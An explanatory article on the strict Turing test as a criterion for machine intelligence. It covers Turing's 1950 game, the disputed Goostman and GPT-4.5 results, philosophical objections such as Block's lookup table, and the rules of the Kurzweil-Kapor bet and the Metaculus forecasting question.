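# The strict Turing test as a criterion for machine intelligence, and forecasts of when it will be passed

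## Turing's imitation game and the call for stricter conditions

A Turing test is a trial in which people converse by text with hidden partners and try to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. For decades programs did badly at it, and the few that fooled anyone relied on simple tricks, but language models have changed that. A language model is a program that learns the statistical patterns of human writing and uses them to predict the next word, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce whole replies by predicting one word after another.

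In 2025 language models passed short Turing tests with ordinary people as judges. Some people think such a pass means little, and would call a machine intelligent only if it passed a strict Turing test, with long conversations and human participants who try hard to expose the machine. Many forecasts of when that will happen are on Metaculus, a website where users estimate how likely an event is, or when it will happen, under rules written in advance. The site combines their estimates into a single forecast. Users have been forecasting the question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* since July 2022.

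### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game played entirely by people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator, who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a shingled cut with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, because the man can also claim to be the real woman.

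Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before if a machine took the man's part. He used this question, which an experiment could settle, in place of "Can machines think?", a question he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that if the meaning of "machine" and "think" depended on how people commonly use the words, the original question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he found absurd.

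Read literally, the substitution has the machine pretending to be a woman, and some commentators think Turing meant that. Later in the paper, however, he gave the other part to a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote an introduction to Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, weighed these passages against Turing's later remarks and concluded that Turing probably did not intend the machine to impersonate a woman. In modern versions, the machine pretends to be a person of either sex.

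All the answers are in writing, preferably typed, and Turing's ideal arrangement was a teleprinter between two rooms. This keeps tone of voice from helping the interrogator. It also separates what he called the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man, so that a machine is not marked down for its appearance. The questions can cover a wide range of subjects. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum, 34,957 plus 70,764. The imagined respondent waits about 30 seconds and gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. A machine could add faster and more accurately, but doing so would give it away. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing said that the computer is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

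Later experimenters usually call the interrogator the judge. They call the human candidate the confederate, though other writers say "foil" or "witness". In a three-party test, which follows the 1950 design, the judge questions one machine and one confederate and says which is human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single candidate and says whether it is human or machine. The two-party form has a forerunner in the 1952 radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, where Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that judges many times and is sometimes dealing with a real man.

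The test's format affects what a score means. In a three-party test, the judge must reject one of the two candidates, so a machine that seems fairly human still loses if the human confederate seems more so. In a two-party test, the judge can call every candidate human, so a machine's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same judges accept real people.

### A criterion and a prediction

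Turing's paper contains two statements about success in the game, and much of the later confusion comes from running them together.

Under Turing's criterion, the judge should be wrong as often with the machine as in the game between a man and a woman. Suppose that men fool the judge in 40 games out of 100 (an example, not Turing's figure). A machine in the man's place must then also fool the judge in about 40. Copeland points out that this makes the man-woman game part of the scoring, not just an introduction to the idea. Others read the criterion more simply. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber takes it to require that judges do no better than chance at identifying the computer. Neither reading includes a time limit.

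Turing's other statement is a prediction that in about fifty years, or around 2000, computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He said they would need a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes), some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he was then working with.

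Turing's 70% figure means that the machine would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time. This describes progress, but it cannot serve as a pass mark under the criterion because it leaves out how often a man would fool the same judge in the same five minutes. A machine that fooled the judge 30% of the time would pass only if men did no better.

Turing's own remarks also suggest that he kept the prediction and the criterion apart. In the 1952 broadcast he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a game with no questions barred, as his colleague Max Newman phrased it. Unless he had moved his forecast back by half a century in under two years, the result he expected by 2000 was easier than a pass. Recent researchers tend to agree. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in passing in *Who are you?* that the five-minute, 70% figure is part of a separate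 prediction, not the criterion.

The paper's criterion does not specify how long the conversation should last, how many judges there should be, or what they should know about computers. Anyone running the test has to decide these things, and a lenient choice can make the test very easy.

### Eugene Goostman

According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program named Eugene Goostman became the first to pass the Turing test in June 2014, at an event the university organised at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges and five programs took part. Each judge had five sessions of five minutes, talking to a program and a human side by side in each. Under the organisers' rule, a program passed if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time.

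Goostman reached 33%, or 10 of 30 judges according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Nine judges would have been exactly 30%, so the milestone depended on one judge.

The 30% figure clearly came from Turing's prediction. Copeland objected, in HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, that the organisers had mistaken a forecast about the year 2000 for a statement of what counts as passing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*, also pointed out that Turing never made 30% the condition for passing. Shieber added that the judges had correctly identified the program almost 70% of the time, so they could usually tell it from a human.

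Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who had been a judge, told Shieber that the five minutes covered both conversations at once and that the system often responded with long delays. He estimated that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each candidate, which leaves almost no chance to follow up on a strange answer.

Goostman also had the advantage of posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy for whom English was a second language. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything. Wrong or evasive answers, which would normally count against a program, fitted the character. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, the program replied that it could not make a choice right now. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4". In *Did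 someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, Joseph Bonneau, a technology researcher at Princeton, told Knibbs that a program could just as easily "pass" by posing as an infant or, with judges who speak only English, as someone who speaks only Bengali.

Goostman's persona was fair by Turing's standards, because he permitted tricks. Proudfoot observes that this permission would let a machine dodge awkward questions by pretending to be a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture and vocabulary. If personas are allowed, guarding against them requires judges with enough time to press the point or enough experience to recognise the trick. Shieber thought that anyone with the slightest familiarity with chatbots could have unmasked Goostman quickly, and that the judges apparently had no such familiarity.

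In 2002 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He therefore had reason to welcome the Reading announcement, and people around the world congratulated him. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) declined the congratulations and called the announcement premature. He argued that the persona of a child with imperfect English in effect restricted a conversation that the organisers had described as unrestricted, and that five minutes gives a program a high chance of fooling naïve judges. When he tried the program himself, it repeated itself word for word, lost track of what he had told it, and could not say how many marbles are in a bowl that holds two after someone adds two more.

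His refusal carries some weight because it went against his interest in the bet. He also had little choice, since the rules he had negotiated with Kapor called for hours of conversation rather than the minutes allowed at Reading. Asked whether Goostman had settled the matter, Kapor answered "Not at all", which *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reprints. Kurzweil had expected something like this. He had written years earlier that Turing was "carefully imprecise" about the rules, and that early claims of a pass would be debunked, probably by himself among others, well before any consensus formed.

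The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted a far higher bar. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* argues that a machine passes only if it can keep up a conversation for a lifetime, as a real pen-pal could, and that fooling any percentage of judges for five minutes is not enough. The standard is admirably demanding, but it is hard to see how anyone would run the experiment.

### What the 2025 results reopened

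Goostman was a weak program, and critics could dismiss it by quoting its replies. That was harder to do with the language model GPT-4.5. In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported three-party tests in which judges took it for the human in 73% of games. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* presents this result as a first under Turing's framework. The conversations still lasted five minutes, and the model still played a character, this time on the researchers' instructions.

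The argument that followed online partly repeated the one from 2014. One side held that nobody should say AI has passed the Turing test until it has done so under conditions like those of the Metaculus question, which calls for a "long, informed, adversarial" test. In a long test, the judges have an extended period to ask questions. In an informed test, the participants know about AI systems and their typical failures. In an adversarial test, the judges work hard to unmask the machine, and the confederates work hard to prove themselves human. A commentator on this side had tried the researchers' public version of the game and identified the human with two questions. He asked how many words his own sentence contained. The machine answered eight, claimed to recount, and answered eight again. The human correctly answered nine and seemed puzzled that anyone would question it.

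The other side replied that Turing himself had set mild conditions, an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning, and that machines had met them a quarter of a century later than he predicted. The first commentator conceded the point about the name "Turing test". He still thought the stricter version was useful for deciding when AI had reached human-level generality, and that the milder one probably was not.

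Somebody also objected that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly turned the user's statements into questions, would have passed by such a lenient definition in 1966. Shieber had made a similar suggestion when discussing Turing's prediction. The 2025 experiments are evidence against this. Judges chose ELIZA as the human in only 23% of games, short of the 30% that the prediction requires, so even the lenient definition excludes some chatbots.

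The concession about the name was probably too quick. The five minutes and the average interrogator both come from Turing's prediction, so treating them as his definition of a pass repeats the mistake made at Reading. GPT-4.5 clearly fulfilled his forecast for the year 2000, but whether it also met his criterion depends on how long the game should last, which he left open. The defenders of the mild test could have made a stronger case about the judges' knowledge. As Copeland notes, Turing stipulated that judges "should not be expert about machines", so that the test would not be biased against the computer. This rules out a panel of AI experts, but a longer conversation is compatible with everything he wrote about the game.

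## Why passing a strict test is taken as evidence of intelligence

Nobody can observe intelligence directly, in a machine or in another person. Harnad (1991) pointed out in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that in practice we all use some form of Turing test on each other. We hear someone talk as a thinking being would, and conclude that they think. Shieber (2004) compared this to measuring length. To find out whether a stick is a metre long, we hold it against something we already accept as a metre long, and if we can see no difference, the stick is a metre long too. The Turing test compares a machine with a person in the same way.

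A stick that matches another in length has that length. It is less obvious that a machine that matches a person in conversation is intelligent, so the test needs an argument to connect the two. In this debate, "intelligence" means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

### The argument from open questioning

Supporters of the test usually rely on some version of this argument:

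1. Conversation can reach almost any field of human competence.
2. The judge chooses the questions, and the machine does not know them in advance.
3. A machine that lacks the competence will fail some of the questions.
4. If a machine keeps succeeding under long and varied questioning, that is therefore evidence that it has the competence.

The basic idea is older than computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, René Descartes held in the seventeenth century that giving meaningful answers to whatever anyone says is the mark of a thinking thing, and he did not believe a machine could do it.

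Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks whether a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day could use "a spring day" instead. The student says that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the student replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the last answer, so a student who had only memorised a commentary on the poem would soon be unable to answer.

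For passing to be evidence of intelligence, text only has to cover enough of human competence for a judge to find the gaps in a machine's. Kurzweil made a stronger claim when he defended his bet that a machine would pass by 2029. He said that written language can represent all of human thought, which would mean that a text test leaves out nothing that matters. This is doubtful, because writing about whether a violin is in tune does not exercise the ability to hear it.

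The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the argument its best-known form in 1984. He said that Turing relied on a "quick-probe assumption", that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. A quick probe is a small test that is easy to run but very hard to pass without many other abilities. Dennett illustrated the idea with a test that counts a city as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that has all of these will almost certainly have theatres, universities and good bookshops as well, even though nothing on the list makes a city great by itself.

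Dennett saw that a small town could cheat on the city test by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. *The flawed Turing test* makes the same objection to Turing's test, citing Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more they will distort it. Passing is weaker evidence of intelligence when someone built the machine in order to pass than when the machine turns out to be able to. But the town can cheat so easily because it knows the probes beforehand. If visitors could ask for anything a great city might have, the town would have to become something close to a great city. Dennett therefore had some reason to call Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" (quoted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*).

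Experiments can partly test whether success at imitation predicts other abilities. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) reports imitation games among nine language models. In each game, one model acted as the judge and tried to tell a copy of itself from a different model that was imitating it. The scores ranked the models much as standard benchmarks do, although they were not based on any benchmark questions. This supports Dennett only modestly, because the nine models are similar kinds of system, none of them was imitating a person, and the judges relied on recognisable habits of style as well as on questions about science and logic.

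### How much a long test adds

Supporters of a strict test care about length because a machine that lacks the relevant competence is less likely to get through a long test by luck. Suppose such a machine gets through any single probe with probability 0.9, and that the probes are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* probes is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.002 for 60 probes, or one every two minutes for two hours.

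People make mistakes too. A person who answers 99% of probes convincingly has only a 55% chance of getting through 60 without a slip, so a judge who rejected candidates for a single odd answer would reject almost half of such people. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how much more often competent candidates pass than incompetent ones.

| Number of probes | Chance that the weak machine gets through | Chance that a person gets through | Ratio |
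|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.55 | about 300 |

One judge at the Reading event in 2014 thought about five probes were possible with each candidate, and the weak machine gets through five probes more often than not. An observer might give a new machine a 1% chance of having the competence, and assume that a competent machine would do as well as a person. The observer should raise that estimate to 1.6% after the machine gets through five probes, and to about 75% after it gets through 60.

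In 1976 the philosopher James Moor argued that passing the test does not prove intelligence but is "a source of good inductive evidence" for it (quoted in Shieber), and that later evidence can always change the conclusion. Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that we credit the machine with intelligence because this would explain why it passed, but that a better explanation is that the machine is following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explains the pass at least as well. Stalker's alternative seems weak, because a machine might be intelligent by following a procedure. The two explanations compete only for someone who already believes that no procedure could amount to thought, and no number of passes will persuade such a person.

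The figure of 0.002 depends heavily on the probes being independent, and in real conversations they often are not. Sixty questions about capital cities, for example, mostly test one ability. If the 60 probes cover six subjects, with ten probes on each, and a machine that passes one probe on a subject passes all ten, its chance of passing the whole conversation is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The judge then learns about as much in two hours as from six independent questions.

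An excuse can also make the results of different probes depend on each other. Eugene Goostman's age and poor English could explain a bad answer on any subject, so a judge who accepted the excuse once had little reason to reject it later. Training can have the same effect. If developers train a model on the questions judges usually ask, its chances improve on all of them together, and judges learn less from its answers about how it would handle an unexpected question.

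A long conversation is stronger evidence of intelligence when the judge is hostile. Two hours of friendly talk about football may contain hundreds of exchanges but only a handful of independent probes. A judge who is trying to unmask the machine has a reason to change the subject, refuse excuses, and look for questions that are difficult for machines. If the judge can find probes that the weak machine gets through only 70% of the time, 18 of them are as likely to expose it as 60 of the easier ones. The judge can also follow up on a strange answer, and the connection between the questions then makes the machine more likely to be caught.

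Confederates also make the test harder for the machine when they work hard at giving plainly human answers. If they convince the judge on 99.9% of probes instead of 99%, their chance of getting through all 60 rises from 55% to 94%. The machine then has to match a much more reliable human performance.

### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber made this kind of reasoning more exact with an idea from theoretical computer science, the interactive proof, in which a "prover" convinces a "verifier" of something through a series of exchanges. Each exchange leaves some chance of error, but the verifier can make that chance as small as she likes by repeating the procedure.

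His example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other, which can be extremely hard to check for graphs with thousands of points. Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs have different structures, and the verifier cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the structures are different, a prover with enough computing power can work out the answer. If they are the same, the scrambled copy could have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2 for one round and 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds in a row.

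In a Turing test the judge is the verifier and the machine is the prover. The machine has to establish a general capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say, including questions that nobody happens to ask. Shieber offers this as an analogy, not a formal proof, and compares the problem to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at it at random. A few darts give a poor estimate, but the share of a hundred darts that land in the red is a good guide to the whole board.

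He supposes that a candidate has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge tries *k* sequences, drawn at random, and accepts a candidate that handles at least three quarters of them. The probability of accepting a candidate below the one-half threshold is then less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. The rule also allows occasional mistakes, so ordinary people are not rejected for one odd answer.

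In Shieber's final version of the argument, each sample is a round of testing that lasts at least a minute. A two-hour conversation has room for 120 rounds, which would put the risk of a false pass below 1 in 1,800. This estimate is too optimistic for a real test, because consecutive minutes of one conversation are not independent and no judge draws questions at random from everything a person could say. Shieber notes that judges who choose each question based on earlier answers could, in theory, do much better than random sampling. But judges could also do much worse if their habits are predictable and the machine's developers know them.

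An interactive proof convinces only the verifier, because nobody else can be sure that her choices were random and secret. Similarly, a Turing test judge who sticks to topics a program handles well can produce an impressive transcript that is worthless as evidence. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Readers of a published transcript therefore have to trust the people who ran the test.

Interactive proofs can also fail when someone runs two at once. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at the same time and sends each judge's remarks to the other judge. Each judge is then talking to a human, so the program passes both tests without writing any of its own replies. Organisers therefore have to make sure that the machine cannot communicate with anyone outside the test.

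### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would never fail a probe but, he argues, would have no intelligence. Because English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so much in an hour, the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say.

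The machine stores the whole list of conversations. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one, and types the fourth. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the judge says. For a longer test, the programmers would only need to make a longer list.

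Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. He compares it to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because an intelligent person is at the other end, except that the programmers finished their work before the judge asked anything. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, but Block drew a general conclusion from it. He called this conclusion psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

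Shieber explains the disagreement with two comparisons. People who reject the Turing test think intelligence is like a cold, which a boy can fake by coughing and complaining, because being ill requires a germ. People who accept the test think it is like fluency in Italian, which a man can't be faking if he has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian. Block's machine is meant to show that even this kind of pretence is conceivable. His human version of the machine is a person who has memorised suitable responses in Chinese but understands only English.

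The obvious reply is that the table would be too big. Suppose there are ten plausible continuations after each word. A conversation of 3,000 words then needs about 10<sup>3000</sup> entries. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even with one entry per atom, the table could cover only about 80 words. Storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say would save space, but if the judge types half the words, the table still needs about 10<sup>1500</sup> entries.

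Shieber calculated how long such a machine could converse before being exposed. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, and he puts the limit for the whole universe at about 10<sup>120</sup> bits. Even if the limit were 10<sup>200</sup> bits, an unrestricted conversation of less than a minute would expose the machine. If it were 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, 800 words would be enough.

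A memorizing machine must also retrieve its answers in time, and a larger store takes longer to search because signals cannot travel faster than light. Shieber (2014) accounts for this delay in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, reducing his estimate of the longest test such a machine could pass from about 37 seconds to about 27. For a machine with a one-mile radius and a more realistic storage density, the estimate is less than six seconds.

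Given these results, a test doesn't need to last two hours to rule out Block's machine. The five minutes allowed at Reading would have been plenty, provided the judges could ask anything and used the time.

Block had expected the objection about size, and his own rough estimate was also 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. His main answer was that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, and an imaginary case can refute a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the tapes could fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the limit on information holds however finely matter divides.

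Block's remaining answer is more troublesome. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only needs to do as well as they do might manage with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Calculations about the size of the universe rule out a complete table of replies, but they do not rule out an unintelligent program this small. To detect one, the judge has to rely on good questions and enough time to ask them. Language models are also far too small to contain a reply to every possible conversation, so a model that passed a long test could not be doing it in the way Block described, but whether what it does instead involves any understanding remains an open question.

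Other critics have questioned whether Block's machine is as unintelligent as it seems. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that if a computer program could reproduce a human mind, an automatic process could convert that program into a table of all its replies, so nobody would have to write the table by hand. The table would then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, and it is not clear why the conversion would remove the intelligence. McDermott claims only that Block cannot dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent. The argument assumes that a program could reproduce a human mind, which many opponents of the Turing test deny. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead accepts that the machine is unintelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings.

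### Evidence, not a definition

Shieber accepts Block's point that an unintelligent machine that passes is conceivable, so passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. Anyone who answers Block by appealing to the size of the universe therefore gives up the claim that intelligence means the ability to pass, but can still claim that passing is very good evidence of intelligence among machines that could actually exist.

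If passing the test is only evidence of intelligence, we can withdraw the verdict when we open the machine and find a gigantic lookup table, which we could not do if passing were the definition. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing made only the weaker claim, that passing is evidence. On their reading, he held that machines that do well in the game in the actual world do in fact think, so a machine that could not exist is no objection.

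Block would say that this gives him most of what he wanted. He is right that if we forbid a machine to rely on an enormous store of replies, we are judging it partly by how it works inside, which is psychologism. Shieber replies that the judge does not need to look inside to check, because a machine with such a store could not last a minute in the test. He claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test might succeed.

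### The strict test as a definition of general intelligence

Forecasters nevertheless need a way to tell when artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. The term usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Matthew Barnett wrote the Metaculus question on the long, informed, adversarial Turing test to provide a workable definition. Responding to a post that had cited him, he said that the post's operational definition was out of date and that his new question defined AGI more thoroughly and clearly.

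A strict Turing test has advantages over the usual alternative, a list of tasks such as an examination, a programming test and a set of puzzles. Any such list covers only a small part of what people can do, and developers can train for it once it is public. In a strict Turing test, the judges can set any of these tasks or invent new ones on the day, so nobody has to decide in advance which abilities make up general intelligence. The test also gives a definite result, an advantage that *Turing's Brainchild* compares to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it clear whether the ball went in.

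Block's lookup table is not much of a problem for a definition of this kind. Forecasters only need the definition to correctly classify systems that somebody might build in the next few decades, and nobody will build the lookup table.

A bigger difficulty is that if passing the test defines general intelligence, a system that fails is not generally intelligent. Turing offered the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, and Shieber regards the arguments against making it necessary as simple and uncontroversial. Block remarks that an intelligent machine might have a "machinish style" that a good judge would recognise. A system could do the work of a lawyer, an engineer and a mathematician and still fail because experts know how such systems write. Under Barnett's definition, it would not count as AGI until it had also learnt to pass for human, so the forecast date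 of the first strict pass could be years after the arrival of the abilities most people care about.

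## The rules of the Kurzweil-Kapor wager and the Metaculus question

Kurzweil and Kapor wrote rules for a strict Turing test twenty years before Barnett did, because Turing's description of the game left out too much to settle a bet. People who want a demanding test still consult both sets of rules. For example, both are referenced in *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which a machine will be able to pass a high-quality Turing test. The market is on Manifold, a website where people trade on the answers to questions with play money.

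### The wager of 2002

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the prediction, the stake and both men's arguments. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) gave the stake as $10,000, which is probably what each man put in, since the foundation only takes bets at even odds.

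*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the full rules. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. A committee of three works out the details of the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and these two members choose a third to represent a middle position. If they cannot agree, the foundation chooses. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation looks for a replacement who shares his views, going by the essay he wrote for the bet.

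The committee picks the judges and the confederates, writes their instructions, specifies the equipment and tries to prevent cheating. Kurzweil's and Kapor's representatives will probably disagree on many of these points, so the third member could have the deciding vote.

Every committee member, judge and confederate has to be "human", which Kurzweil and Kapor defined with the technology of 2029 in mind. A human is a biological person with no neural implants, no genetic enhancement beyond what existed in 2001, and no help from an external computer. The last condition makes more sense as a ban on getting help from a computer during the test, because read literally it might exclude anyone who owns a phone. Under such a ban, a judge could not run a candidate's answers through software that detects machine-written text.

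The machine can use any technology, but not biological neurons or a person. This rules out Shieber's trick of relaying remarks between two judges, because a person would then be writing the machine's replies.

In each trial, three judges each interview four candidates: the machine and three confederates. The judges must not know the confederates personally or by reputation. Each interview lasts two hours, so each judge spends eight hours asking questions and the trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews. By comparison, each judge at the 2014 Reading event spent 25 minutes on the whole test.

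The judges and candidates communicate only by text, in the style of a 2001 instant-messaging chat. They can discuss anything, and the candidates do not have to tell the truth about their lives. Kurzweil thought questions about their lives were somewhat harder for the machine, because it has to invent a consistent human history while the human confederates can describe their own. Kapor expected the machine to fail on these questions. He argued that most of what people know about having a body and feelings has never appeared in a book, so a machine that had learnt from books could not talk about it convincingly.

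Confederates can also invent a history, but they have little reason to, because the rules require them to respond in as human a way as possible. If one did, a judge who caught a candidate contradicting himself about his childhood could not be sure that the candidate was the machine.

After the interviews, each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine, and then ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine passes only if it meets both of these conditions:

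- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the three confederates. The median is the middle one of a candidate's three ranks, so ranks of 1, 3 and 4 give a median of 3.

The ranking protects Kapor against lenient judges. If the judges called every candidate human, the machine would meet the verdict condition even if it seemed less human than the three real people, but the judges would still have to rank it against them.

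### What Kurzweil and Kapor left to the committee

Kurzweil and Kapor's rules let the committee use its best judgment in choosing judges. The judges need not be experts, so the committee could choose computer scientists, novelists or members of the public. Both men seem to have had capable judges in mind. Kapor wrote that a computer could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it", and Kurzweil said that passing takes human-level intelligence if the judge is competent. But the rules do not require judges to be capable or to try to unmask the machine.

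Where the rules leave a gap, the committee must follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can. Turing wrote little there about the judge's abilities beyond the "average interrogator" in his prediction. Kurzweil's representative could therefore reasonably argue for ordinary judges, even though Kurzweil himself complained about naïve judges after the Reading event.

The rules also lack a method for combining the results of separate trials. A session has at least three trials, but both pass conditions apply to the votes from a single trial. If a machine passed one trial and failed two, Kurzweil could say that a computer had passed the Turing test, and Kapor could say that it had failed most of the time. The difficulty of the test depends heavily on whether a machine must pass one trial, most of them or all of them.

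It is also unclear whether the same judges take part in every trial. If they do, by the second trial they will already have talked to the machine for two hours and may recognise its style.

The two men can still fix these problems by agreeing to change the rules, but only if a rule is unfair, impossible to carry out, inconsistent with the other rules, or inconsistent with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The last ground could cause trouble if the judges identify a machine because it is obviously cleverer than the confederates. Kurzweil might then argue that the test had failed to measure human-level intelligence and needed changing. A user discussing *AGI When?* recalled somebody making a similar argument, that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because a machine was not stupid enough. The user disagreed, and I think the text of the bet supports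 the user, because Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to impersonate a person as well as how hard it is to be clever.

Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a test session before 2029 and choose the machine, but a bettor or committee member who calls one has to find the money for it. The foundation does not have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a machine passes any session, so he could have three attempts.

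Tests that other people organise do not count. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* states that the foundation will arrange a Turing test and decide the winner from that test alone, so GPT-4.5's results in 2025 do not affect the bet. According to Baer and colleagues, however, the foundation first asks the two bettors whether they agree on the outcome and adjudicates only if they do not, so the bet may be settled without a test if either man concedes.

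### Metaculus question 11861

Metaculus opened Barnett's question on 19 July 2022 and will close it on 1 January 2100 at the latest. In the background text, which Manifold reproduces, Barnett explains that he wanted a test that would be extremely difficult for a machine to pass without common sense, wide knowledge of the world, skill at deception and the ability to reason at least as well as people. He defined each word in the question's title.

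Barnett defines a Turing test as any trial in which an AI system is instructed to pretend to be human and judges are instructed to tell it from human confederates. The test can take any format and use any medium that allows natural language, such as typed chat or a video call. Since the question concerns the first pass of any kind, organisers who want a machine to succeed can choose whichever medium suits it best.

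Under the Metaculus question, a test is long if the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours. This is less precise than the wager, in which every judge talks to every candidate for two hours. A machine questioned by four judges in a row, for half an hour each, would meet the Metaculus requirement. Barnett probably did not intend this, and the people who settle the question could reject such a test as badly designed.

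For the test to be informed, every judge and every confederate must have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. Expert judges know which questions to ask. Expert confederates know what a machine would probably say, so they can avoid sounding like one and show abilities that machines lack. Barnett did not say what makes someone an expert, and the failures that matter change with each generation of models. A researcher who last studied chatbots in 2022 might look for mistakes that newer systems no longer make.

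Unlike Kurzweil and Kapor, Barnett also did not require the judges and confederates to be strangers. Such a rule would matter more in his test than in theirs, because experts on the failures of AI often know each other. A judge who recognised a colleague's jokes would identify a human without learning anything about the machine.

For the test to be adversarial, judges and confederates must try in good faith, and to the best of their abilities, to defeat the AI. Barnett added that they should understand that this is their only role and that they fail collectively if the AI passes. A confederate who imitates a chatbot for fun breaks this rule. It is less clear what to do about a confederate who is merely tired or bored after an hour and a half. Barnett did not ask organisers to pay people for defeating the AI.

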